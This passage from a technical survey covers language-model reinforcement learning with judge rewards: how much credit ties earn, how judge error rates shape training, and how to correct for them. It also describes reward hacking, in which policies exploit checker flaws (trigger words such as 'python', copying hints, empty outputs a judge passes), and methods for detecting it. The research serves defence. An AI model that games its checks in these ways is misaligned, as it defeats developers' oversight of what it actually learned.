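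Averaging several grades also removes ties, but this alone doesn't show that the tied answers differed in quality. *IRPM* (2026) describes a reward model that scores each answer on its own. It gave equal scores to 8.2% of the pairs, but to only 0.47% after the researchers averaged eight scores per answer. Averages of noisy scores are rarely identical, so even two equally good answers would usually get different averages. Checking whether the new order is right requires an outside standard, as in Landesberg's test.

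De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured how often verdicts reverse when the answers switch order. Two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 model judged 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality, with each pair presented in both orders. The figures are percentages of the pairs.

| Result | Smaller judge (4B) | Larger judge (31B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
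| Declared ties | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Contradictory verdicts, all pairs | 29.9 | 10.3 |
| Contradictory verdicts, people rated the arguments about equally | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| Contradictory verdicts, people strongly preferred one argument | 22.7 | 2.6 |

Both judges rarely declared a tie, so most unresolved pairs came from contradictory verdicts. The larger judge contradicted itself mainly on close pairs, so treating its contradictions as ties is reasonable. The smaller judge also contradicted itself on more than a fifth of pairs in which one argument was clearly better. If it behaved the same way when comparing rollouts with a reference, counting ties as success (c = 1) would pass a clearly worse rollout at least 22.7% of the time, and counting them as failure (c = 0) would fail a clearly better one at least as often.

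De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also did a training run in which the smaller model was both policy and judge, comparing its own rollouts with one another. After training, it left 47.3% of the test pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%. Their reward did not use a fixed tie credit. But if such a judge compared a policy with an equally good reference and ties counted as full successes (c = 1), the increase in unresolved pairs would raise the pass rate from 67% to 74% without any improvement in the answers.

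Some ties occur because both answers are bad. *SoliReward* (2025) examines these in reward models for video generation. Its annotators labelled videos one at a time for faults such as deformed bodies, so two videos with the same bad label could differ greatly in how bad they were. When the researchers added 150,000 pairs of bad videos to the training data as ties, the reward model became less accurate, and the video generator trained with it depicted people less faithfully. Pairs of bad answers to a text prompt probably pose a similar problem. If the reference is "ice floats because it is cold" and the rollout is "ice floats because it is hard", a judge may well rate them equal, and setting c = 1 would reward the rollout.

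### A tie as a margin

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed a model in which a tie means that the judge perceives too small a difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply it to language models. Let d be the quality of the rollout minus the quality of the reference. The judge perceives d with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, the model gives

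P(win) = σ(d − α)

P(loss) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With c = 0 the expected reward is therefore σ(d − α). With c = 1 it is 1 − σ(−d − α), which equals σ(d + α). The two credits use the same curve, shifted by α in opposite directions. With c = 0, a rollout has an even chance of passing if it is better than the reference by α. With c = 1, it has an even chance if it is worse by α. Setting c to 1 thus amounts to a noisy test of whether the rollout is not worse than the reference by more than the margin α.

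Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed that two equally good answers tie half the time, which makes α the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the expected reward for this value.

| Quality gap d | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| +1 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| +2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

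Because this judge is noisy, a policy at parity with the reference earns 0.75 with c = 1 instead of the full reward, and it can still gain a little by surpassing the reference. Most of the gain comes before parity, since improving from −2 to 0 raises the expected reward by 0.46 and improving from 0 to +2 raises it by only 0.21. With c = 0, the first improvement raises it by 0.21 and the second by 0.46.

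The same holds for uniform groups. If all eight rollouts have a gap of +2, 70% of groups are uniform when ties count as success (c = 1) and 7% when they count as failure (c = 0). At a gap of −2, these percentages are reversed. With half credit, 7% are uniform in both cases.

The judge's instructions can change the margin. A judge told to ignore minor differences should declare more ties, which corresponds to a larger α. If equally good answers then tied 80% of the time, a rollout with a gap of −1 would pass 77% of the time instead of 52% with c = 1. With c = 0, the same instruction would make passing harder. A developer who rewards ties should therefore test the wording of the tie option on answers of known quality before training.

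Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when people who must pick a winner choose at random between answers they consider equal, and a developer fits the standard Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties, to their choices. The fitted quality gaps are too small. With the α used above, a true gap of 2 would appear as about 1.6. The order of the answers stays the same, so the error matters more when a reward model has to measure how much better one answer is than when a developer only needs a ranking.

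Interpreting a tie as a margin depends on the Rao–Kupper model. Chen, Yang and colleagues also used Davidson's model, which has no threshold and assumes that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of a win and a loss. In both models, ties are most likely between equally good answers, and the models can be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Experiments on ties

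No published reinforcement learning experiment appears to compare tie credits of 0, 0.5 and 1 with everything else kept the same, and none seems to use a judge that gives the full reward to every rollout at least as good as the reference. The closest experiments vary how ties are treated, but in other kinds of training.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, trained models to predict the next state of simple puzzles such as mazes and the box-pushing game Sokoban. A program compared pairs of predictions with the true next state and selected the more accurate one. If both were equally wrong, the researchers either left the pair out or labelled it 0.5, which trains the model to treat both predictions as equally likely. They tried both options with a basic method that chose starting states at random and with RENEW, which favours states where the model is uncertain. The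 table shows the average prediction error over five runs with its 95% confidence interval, and lower is better.

| Puzzle and method | Ties left out | Ties labelled 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, basic | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze, RENEW | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding tiles, basic | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding tiles, RENEW | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban, basic | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
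| Sokoban, RENEW | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Labelling ties had a small and inconsistent effect. It helped the basic method on Sokoban but slightly hurt RENEW on the same puzzle, and the confidence intervals overlap in every row. The comparison provides little evidence about language models, because the models were small, the program made no mistakes, and its verdicts were used to train a predictor of puzzle states directly instead of serving as a reward.

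Chen, Yang and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on language models. DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without computing a separate reward. For each sentence, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations, which an automatic metric scored. The two translations with the most different scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a tied pair.

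Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so the researchers labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner in each tied pair. Adding tied pairs labelled this way lowered translation quality and kept the policy closer to the starting model. They saw the same pattern in a summarization task. When they changed DPO to use the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model and labelled the tied pairs as ties, they could add the pairs without losing quality. This supports labelling ties as ties rather than forcing a choice, at least in DPO, but it doesn't help a developer choose between c = 0 and c = 1.

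Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, used half credit in reinforcement learning, although they compared rollouts with one another and had no reference answer. Their judge compared every pair among eight rollouts on each of three to five criteria. A rollout's win rate on a criterion was

(wins + ½ · ties) / 7

so three wins, two ties and two losses gave 4/7, or 0.57. A further calculation combined the win rates on all criteria into one reward.

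When responses in a group are compared with each other, counting a tie as half a win keeps the group's average win rate on every criterion at 0.5. With any other credit, the average would depend on how many ties the judge declared. Half credit doesn't fix the average in comparisons with a reference, because the reference receives no reward.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 63.0 on four chat and writing benchmarks. The average was 57.9 when the judge graded each rollout separately and nothing else changed. The gain comes from comparing rollouts, and it can't be attributed to half credit because Shen and colleagues did not try other values for a tie.

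With several criteria, a developer can also use a rule between rewarding all ties and rewarding none. In *GPDPO* (2026), one rollout counts as better than another if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. The researchers examined pairs of rollouts from a training run that rewarded correctness and suitable length, and found 52,421 that met this rule. Of these, 88% were tied on one of the two criteria, so requiring an improvement on both would have left only 6,374.

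The same rule could decide whether a rollout passes against a reference. An explanation of why ice floats would pass if it was as accurate as the reference and clearer, but not if it only equalled the reference in both. The rule would become harsh with a long list of criteria, because a rollout that was slightly weaker on one of them would fail even if it was better on all the others.

### When a tie should earn the full reward

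No experiment has directly tested how much credit a tie should get, so the following recommendations are inferences from the calculations above and the purpose of the reference answer.

A credit of 1 for ties makes sense if the reference sets a minimum standard and another part of the reward provides the incentive to improve. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a comparison with the starting model's answer to their factuality reward to prevent a loss of helpfulness. Rewarding ties would have suited that purpose, but they rewarded only wins, which also encouraged the policy to become more helpful than the starting model and may have been welcome. With c = 1, the comparison would have had little effect until helpfulness began to fall. Many verdicts would have been the same across rollouts, but this would have done no harm because the factuality terms would still have distinguished the rollouts.

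A tie should also earn the full reward if the reference is close to the best possible answer. Match judging is the extreme case, since it in effect gives full credit for a tie with a correct answer. With c = 0, only a mistaken verdict could earn a reward on the train question. The same danger exists for a legal question if an expert's reference already covers every relevant point. A verdict that a rollout beat such a reference may reflect the rollout's extra length or more confident tone.

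For an ordinary reference, c = 1 can reward copying. If the references come from the starting model, the policy earns most of the reward by staying as it is. If they come from another model, the policy can learn to imitate that model's typical answers, since these are likely to tie. In both cases it gains little by trying for a better answer, especially if the attempt might fail. An unusual analogy might make the best explanation of why ice floats, but it might also confuse a ten-year-old, so a standard explanation is a safer way to avoid a loss.

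A credit of 1 can also reward answers that are hard to judge. A vague answer may earn a tie because the judge finds no definite mistake in it, and a long answer may earn one because the judge overlooks its mistakes. If contradictory verdicts count as ties, the policy also benefits from any answer whose verdict depends on the order in which the two answers are shown. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give contradictory verdicts on every pair, so every rollout would pass with c = 1 and fail with c = 0.

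Counting ties as failure (c = 0) has nearly the opposite drawbacks. Training favours risky answers over reliable ones, and a weak policy rarely gets any reward against a strong reference. Half credit avoids both extremes and is a reasonable default when the reference is neither a minimum standard nor close to the best possible answer. But it still gives some reward for ties caused by the judge's limitations.

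As with grades, recording wins, ties and losses separately can reveal changes that don't show up in the average reward. If ties count as successes (c = 1), a policy that wins 60% of its comparisons, ties 35% and loses 5% has an average reward of 0.95. If it later wins only 10%, ties 85% and loses 5%, its average reward is still 0.95.

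## How the judge's mistakes affect training

If a judge's error rates are known, a short formula gives the average reward that a policy will earn. Let q be the share of rollouts that do the task. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of these good rollouts that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad rollouts that it passes. The expected binary reward is

q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · q

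If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a policy that always fails gets an average reward of 0.05, one that succeeds half the time gets 0.475, and one that always succeeds gets 0.9.

### Random errors

Gupta and Joshi call errors random if they depend only on whether the rollout is good. Every bad rollout then has the same 5% chance of passing, whatever its wording. The expected reward rises linearly with q, with slope J = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant FPR cancels. The expected rewards of good and bad rollouts differ by J, which is 0.85 here and 1 for a perfect judge.

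To a first approximation, training makes a kind of output more likely if it passes more often than the policy's average rollout. If the judge's errors are random, and it passes 90% of good rollouts (the true positive rate, TPR) and 5% of bad ones (the false positive rate, FPR), the average pass rate lies between the two, so training favours good rollouts. This holds as long as TPR exceeds FPR, though a small gap makes learning slow. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts can't distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, and if FPR is higher, training favours bad rollouts.

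### Why false positives weigh most on hard tasks

The share of rewarded rollouts that are good is

q · TPR / (FPR + (TPR − FPR) · q)

On a hard task with q = 0.02, the share of rewards that go to good rollouts is 0.018/0.067, or about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the rewards go to bad rollouts, even though the judge rejects 95% of bad rollouts.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false positives increase when passes are rare. If R is the expected reward, the average gap between the advantages of good and bad rollouts in a large group, as a fraction of the gap under a perfect judge, is

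J · √(q(1 − q) / (R(1 − R)))

The table's last column shows this fraction for the same judge.

| Success rate q | Expected reward | Rewarded rollouts that are good | Signal relative to a perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 95% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.220 | 82% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.067 | 27% | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 15% | 0.36 |

At q = 0.02, 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain no passes, 29% contain only false passes, and 14% contain at least one good rollout that passed. The policy still improves on average because the false passes are spread over many bad outputs, each of which usually fails.

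Reducing false negatives would help little here. Raising TPR from 0.9 to 1 would increase the share of rewards that go to good rollouts from 27% to 29%, while halving FPR would increase it to 42%. On easy tasks, reducing false negatives helps more than reducing false positives. If q = 0.95, two thirds of the rollouts that the judge fails are good, and GRPO gives these rare fails large negative advantages.

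### Strict and loose cutoffs

A looser cutoff makes the judge pass more good rollouts and more bad ones. For example, a strict cutoff might give a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01, while a loose one might give a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10.

| Success rate q | Cutoff | Rewarded rollouts that are good | Signal relative to a perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Strict | 55% | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | Loose | 16% | 0.37 |
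| 0.5 | Strict | 98% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | Loose | 90% | 0.85 |

The strict cutoff is better on the hard task, and the loose one is better on the easier task. They work equally well when the success rate is about 13%. This comparison assumes large groups. In groups of eight at q = 0.02, the strict cutoff gives less noisy feedback but gives it less often, because it leaves 84% of groups without a pass, compared with 37% for the loose cutoff.

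Someone choosing by J alone would pick the loose cutoff at every success rate, because its J is 0.85 and the strict cutoff's is 0.59. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers give conflicting advice, some recommending a high J and others a high share of correct passes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on programming tasks with unit tests as the checker and added false negatives and false positives at rates from 5% to 50%. Ten pairs of runs had the two rates swapped, such as 5% false negatives and 50% false positives in one run and the reverse in the other. The run with more false positives reached a lower peak score in six pairs, a higher one in three and the same score in one. Each setting had essentially one random seed, and the researchers caution that the differences don't show that either error is generally more important to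 avoid.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

An FPR of 5% can mean that every bad rollout has a 5% chance of passing. It can also mean that the judge always passes the 5% of bad rollouts that begin with a certain phrase and rejects the rest. The expected reward at the start of training is the same, but in the second case rollouts with the phrase pass more often than average, so training makes the phrase more common. As it spreads, the FPR rises towards 1. If the judge still rejects 10% of good rollouts, a policy that always uses the phrase gets more reward than a policy that always does the task.

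Gupta and Joshi call errors systematic if they depend on a property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. They take the distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on arithmetic problems checked by a program. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6% of problems after training with an error-free checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead an opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because real attempts to solve the problem soon passed more often.

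The damage depended on how much more often an output passed if it contained the trigger, and on how often the policy produced the trigger before training. A policy that never produces a trigger cannot get a reward for it, so the same flaw in a judge can ruin one policy without harming another.

Systematic false negatives also change what the policy learns. When the checker rejected English answers, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

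Real errors cluster. In one analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, though this may partly reflect the difficulty of the prompts. In another, a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. The same judge's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models that wrote the answers became stronger, so error rates measured before training may not hold by the end.

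### The same wrong answer on many prompts

The effect of an error also depends on how many prompts share it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) varied only this number and held the false-positive rate fixed. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, a program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In one condition the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64.

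| Condition | Wrong share of rewarded answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Each wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and much of it came from one collapsed run out of ten. With triple the learning rate, however, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar result.

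Li and colleagues trace the effect to the parameters that a policy uses for every prompt. If the checker accepts "35" as the answer to 6 × 7, the reward makes "35" more likely on other problems too. Where the checker rejects it, training pushes it back down. Let u be the share of prompts that accept the wrong answer and V the policy's average pass rate. In a simplified version of their model, the wrong answer gains on the correct one if

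u > V

and loses ground otherwise. At an average pass rate of 50%, an error that a quarter of the prompts accept would shrink, while one that three quarters accept would grow. V rises as the policy improves, so an error can grow early in training and shrink later. In the full model, prompts on which the policy often gives the wrong answer count for more than prompts on which it rarely does.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, so that training on one problem couldn't affect another. The number of problems sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference.

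In theory, a long enough run with a KL penalty would avoid both effects. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the policy's probability for an output is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. If the starting model gives a correct answer three times as often as a wrong answer that the judge accepts, the trained policy does too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a strong KL penalty did preserve the starting model's proportions, but the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% when each error affected only one problem.

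Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors from the checker. Removing the one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing errors specific to single problems led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. If this carries over to language models, a judge that accepts the same empty phrase on every prompt is more dangerous than wrong references that each affect one prompt. The researchers did not test a judge or a policy of realistic size.

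### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the exact condition for this under idealized training with infinitely small steps. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct output. Let a be the probability that an output passes and h the share of passing outputs that are wrong. The probability of a correct output is then a(1 − h). Writing a′ and h′ for the rates at which a and h change, correctness falls when

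a · h′ > (1 − h) · a′

Correctness can fall even as the reward rises, if the loss from a larger share of passing outputs being wrong exceeds the gain from more outputs passing. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues also work out when h grows. Let G, H and N be the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. The wrong share grows if

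(H − G) · (G − N) + h · |H − G|² > 0

where the first product is large when the directions align. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so errors that are already common tend to become more so. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness improved throughout when 10% of passes were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

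### How much noise training tolerates

Several studies reversed a checker's verdicts at random to see how many wrong verdicts training can withstand. In addition to the study by Plesner and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi cover *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), and *Noise-Corrected GRPO* by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026). The table gives the results as Gupta and Joshi report them.

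| Study | Checker | Errors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rad and colleagues | Unit tests | Random, J = 0.3 | Score of 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, against 20.8 without errors |
| Lv and colleagues | Answer-matching program | Verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Lv and colleagues | Answer-matching program | Verdicts reversed on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
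| Plesner and colleagues | Unit tests | Verdicts reversed for up to 15% of groups | Best score within 2 points of training without errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | Unit tests | Verdicts reversed for 10% of single rollouts | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Programs and reward models | Single verdicts reversed independently | Loss of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model |

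Reversing every verdict in a group may do less harm than reversing single verdicts, because groups whose verdicts are all the same stay uniform. Reversing single verdicts at a rate of 10% would create a false difference in 57% of uniform groups of eight. El Mansouri and colleagues' largest losses may have occurred partly because their training setup omitted GRPO's limit on the size of updates.

Some of the apparent tolerance for the judge's mistakes may come from the policies being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so a good result under heavy noise may be weak evidence of how well another policy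 would do.

Wrong references do more harm than low rates of random error might suggest, because the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced references with a model's own wrong answers and used a program to check for matches. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

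Real judges' errors appear to do more harm than their error rates suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that in Yan and colleagues' training runs, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. If these accuracies come from VerifyBench, where half the answers are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 81% then gives a J of 0.62, which should only have slowed learning. The likely explanation is that the judges' errors were systematic. Plesner and colleagues also used judges of different sizes, and the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

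### A preregistered test of natural false positives

Systematic errors don't always harm the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The checkers were programs that ran about three unit tests per task, and an extended version of MBPP adds about 105 more. Of the starting model's solutions that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones. This is a share of the passes, so it isn't the FPR in the formula above.

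Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks with five random seeds. One set of policies got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. After 400 steps, the policies trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching change in ability.

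The share of rewarded solutions that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. It also did not grow when the run was continued to 800 steps. Zhang examined all 2,821 such solutions and classified 47.6% as actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests.

In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false according to the extra tests, so the policy had an incentive to produce wrong code. But the untrained model already produced most of the same wrong results, and training had little to reinforce. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong solutions were different programs. Li and colleagues suggest that the incentive also had little effect because each error affected only its own task. Under their model, however, such errors should decline, and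 Zhang found no change.

Two other small models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results. The experiment was too small to detect every loss below 1.5 points. A policy that is larger or trained for longer might also learn to exploit the tests. A judge's errors could be easier to exploit, because one phrase may work on many prompts.

Zhang's method for locating the errors takes little compute. Before training, the starting model wrote 16 solutions per task, and a program counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would produce false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers could apply this method to a judge by having an independent grader check a sample of the answers the judge passes for each prompt.

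### Recovering rejected answers

Gupta and Joshi report that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, format or notation caused most of these false negatives. Xu, Li and colleagues then had a judge with 1.5 billion parameters review only the program's rejections. Policies trained this way averaged 54.5%, compared with 51.8% for those trained with the program alone, and each training step took 6% longer.

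Because the judge can only turn fails into passes, it raises both TPR and FPR. On hard prompts, where most rejected answers are wrong, even a low FPR could cancel the benefit. Xu and colleagues did not report the judge's FPR, but the higher scores suggest it was low enough in their setting. Huang and colleagues' hybrid of a program and a judge gained a similar 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

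### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction solves the expected-reward formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a pass becomes a reward of 1.12 and a fail becomes −0.06. A good rollout then gets 1 on average and a bad one gets 0, as they would from a perfect judge. When TPR and FPR are close, dividing by their difference makes these values very large and the updates noisy.

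This correction shifts and rescales every reward in a group equally, so GRPO's normalization would cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced the group's own standard deviation with a scale that stays fixed or changes slowly.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR. It replaces the usual advantage with a weight of 1 − TPR for each pass and −TPR for each fail. In the example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so the policy learns mainly from its failures.

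According to the formula at the start of this section, random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, so neither correction needs to fix the direction. Their benefit may come from how they weight the prompts. When only one answer to a prompt passes, ordinary GRPO inflates that answer's advantage, and on hard prompts the judge has often passed it by mistake. Both corrections avoid this inflation.

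In one test, Cai and colleagues set an answer-matching program's false-positive rate to 20% and its false-negative rate to 5% or 45%, depending on the format of the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training without a correction lowered its average to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. Overestimating the error rates harmed the backward correction more than the forward one.

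They also trained with the errors that a program and a judge naturally make. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500, where the program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In two further conditions, a small judge reviewed some of the program's rejections. One condition used the small judge's verdicts to change rewards, and the other used them to estimate the false-negative rate for the forward correction. The table shows averages over the same six benchmarks.

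| Policy | Before training | Program | Judge | Program with reviews | Program with forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the judge's rewards produced a worse policy than training with the program's rewards in every case. It also made the Llama model worse than before training, even though the judge's J was about 0.5. Having the judge review rejections helped only one of the four policies, which conflicts with Xu and colleagues' results, possibly because the judge reviewed only a small random sample, so two equally correct answers could get different rewards. The forward correction beat the program alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points,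 much less than its gain with artificial errors.

Neither correction is designed for errors that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when given the true error rates, and that no study has tested either correction on an error that the policy exploits.

### Correcting with audits

Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether accepted outputs are wrong. If the checker returns the same verdicts in a case where every passing output is correct and a case where some are not, the rewards, the updates and the rest of the record are also the same. As with Cole's two sets of scores that produced identical grades, only an outside check of correctness can distinguish the two cases.

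Moya and colleagues' remedy uses such checks, which they call audits, to change the updates:

1. An auditor labels some of the accepted outputs as correct or wrong.
2. An algorithm computes the parameter change that would most reduce the probability of the outputs labelled wrong.
3. It removes the part of this change that would affect the overall pass rate.
4. It adds the rest to the ordinary update.

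The added change does not affect the pass rate, so if the checker accepts every correct output, any decrease in accepted errors must come with an equal increase in correct outputs. In the simulation, the correction without the third step initially made both accepted errors and correct outputs less likely.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker program looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying it earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of outputs on test prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted output, and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them.

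The task favoured the method because there was one obvious kind of error, which the model had already learned from examples, and the audits made no mistakes. A judge of free text may have many weaknesses, and a sample of audits can correct only the ones it catches and others like them.

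## When the policy learns to satisfy the judge instead of the task

A rising training reward can mean that the policy is getting better at the task, or only at passing the judge. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to score the policy's outputs with an independent grader whose verdicts never enter the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the independent grader's score stalls or falls, reward hacking is the likely cause.

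### Comparing the reward with an independent score

The average reward rarely matches the true success rate exactly, even when training is going well. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good rollouts and 5% of bad ones, and its errors are random. As the true success rate grows from 20% to 60%, the average reward grows from 0.22 to 0.56. If the reward then climbs to 0.80 while the success rate falls to 40%, the policy must have moved towards outputs that the judge grades less accurately, because the original error rates would give an average reward of only 0.39.

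Known error rates also put a ceiling on the reward. If this judge keeps rejecting one good rollout in ten, the average reward can't exceed 0.9 however good the policy becomes, so a reward of 0.97 would be a reason to read the outputs. The policy may have learned to phrase correct answers in a form the judge recognizes, which would be harmless.

The independent grader also needs to score enough outputs. With only 100, a pass rate near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which could hide a slow decline. Scoring 1,000 reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

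### A better judge that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics in several runs, each with a different grader. In every run, an answer-matching program checked each answer first. In one run, its result was final. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge compared each rejected answer with the reference and could overturn the rejection. A third run used a fine-tuned version of that judge.

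To create the fine-tuning data, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 problems eight times each, and GPT-4o labelled the answers right or wrong. The small judge then graded these answers repeatedly, and the researchers trained it on about 20,000 of its own analyses that agreed with GPT-4o's verdict. This improved its results on a fixed test made up only of answers that the program had rejected. The benchmark scores in the table are averages from the best stage of each run. The policy started at 41.0.

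| Judge reviewing the program's rejections | Share of its passes that were correct | Share of correct answers it passed | Benchmark score after training | Exploited by the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Untrained | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

To check whether the rewards were deserved, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each saved copy of the policy on 1,000 training questions. With the program alone and with the untrained judge, GPT-4o's score stayed close to the training reward. With the fine-tuned judge, the score and the reward diverged when the policy began producing the empty and meaningless outputs described earlier. At its best, that run still scored 55.6, so someone who saw only this figure would have concluded that the judge had helped a little.

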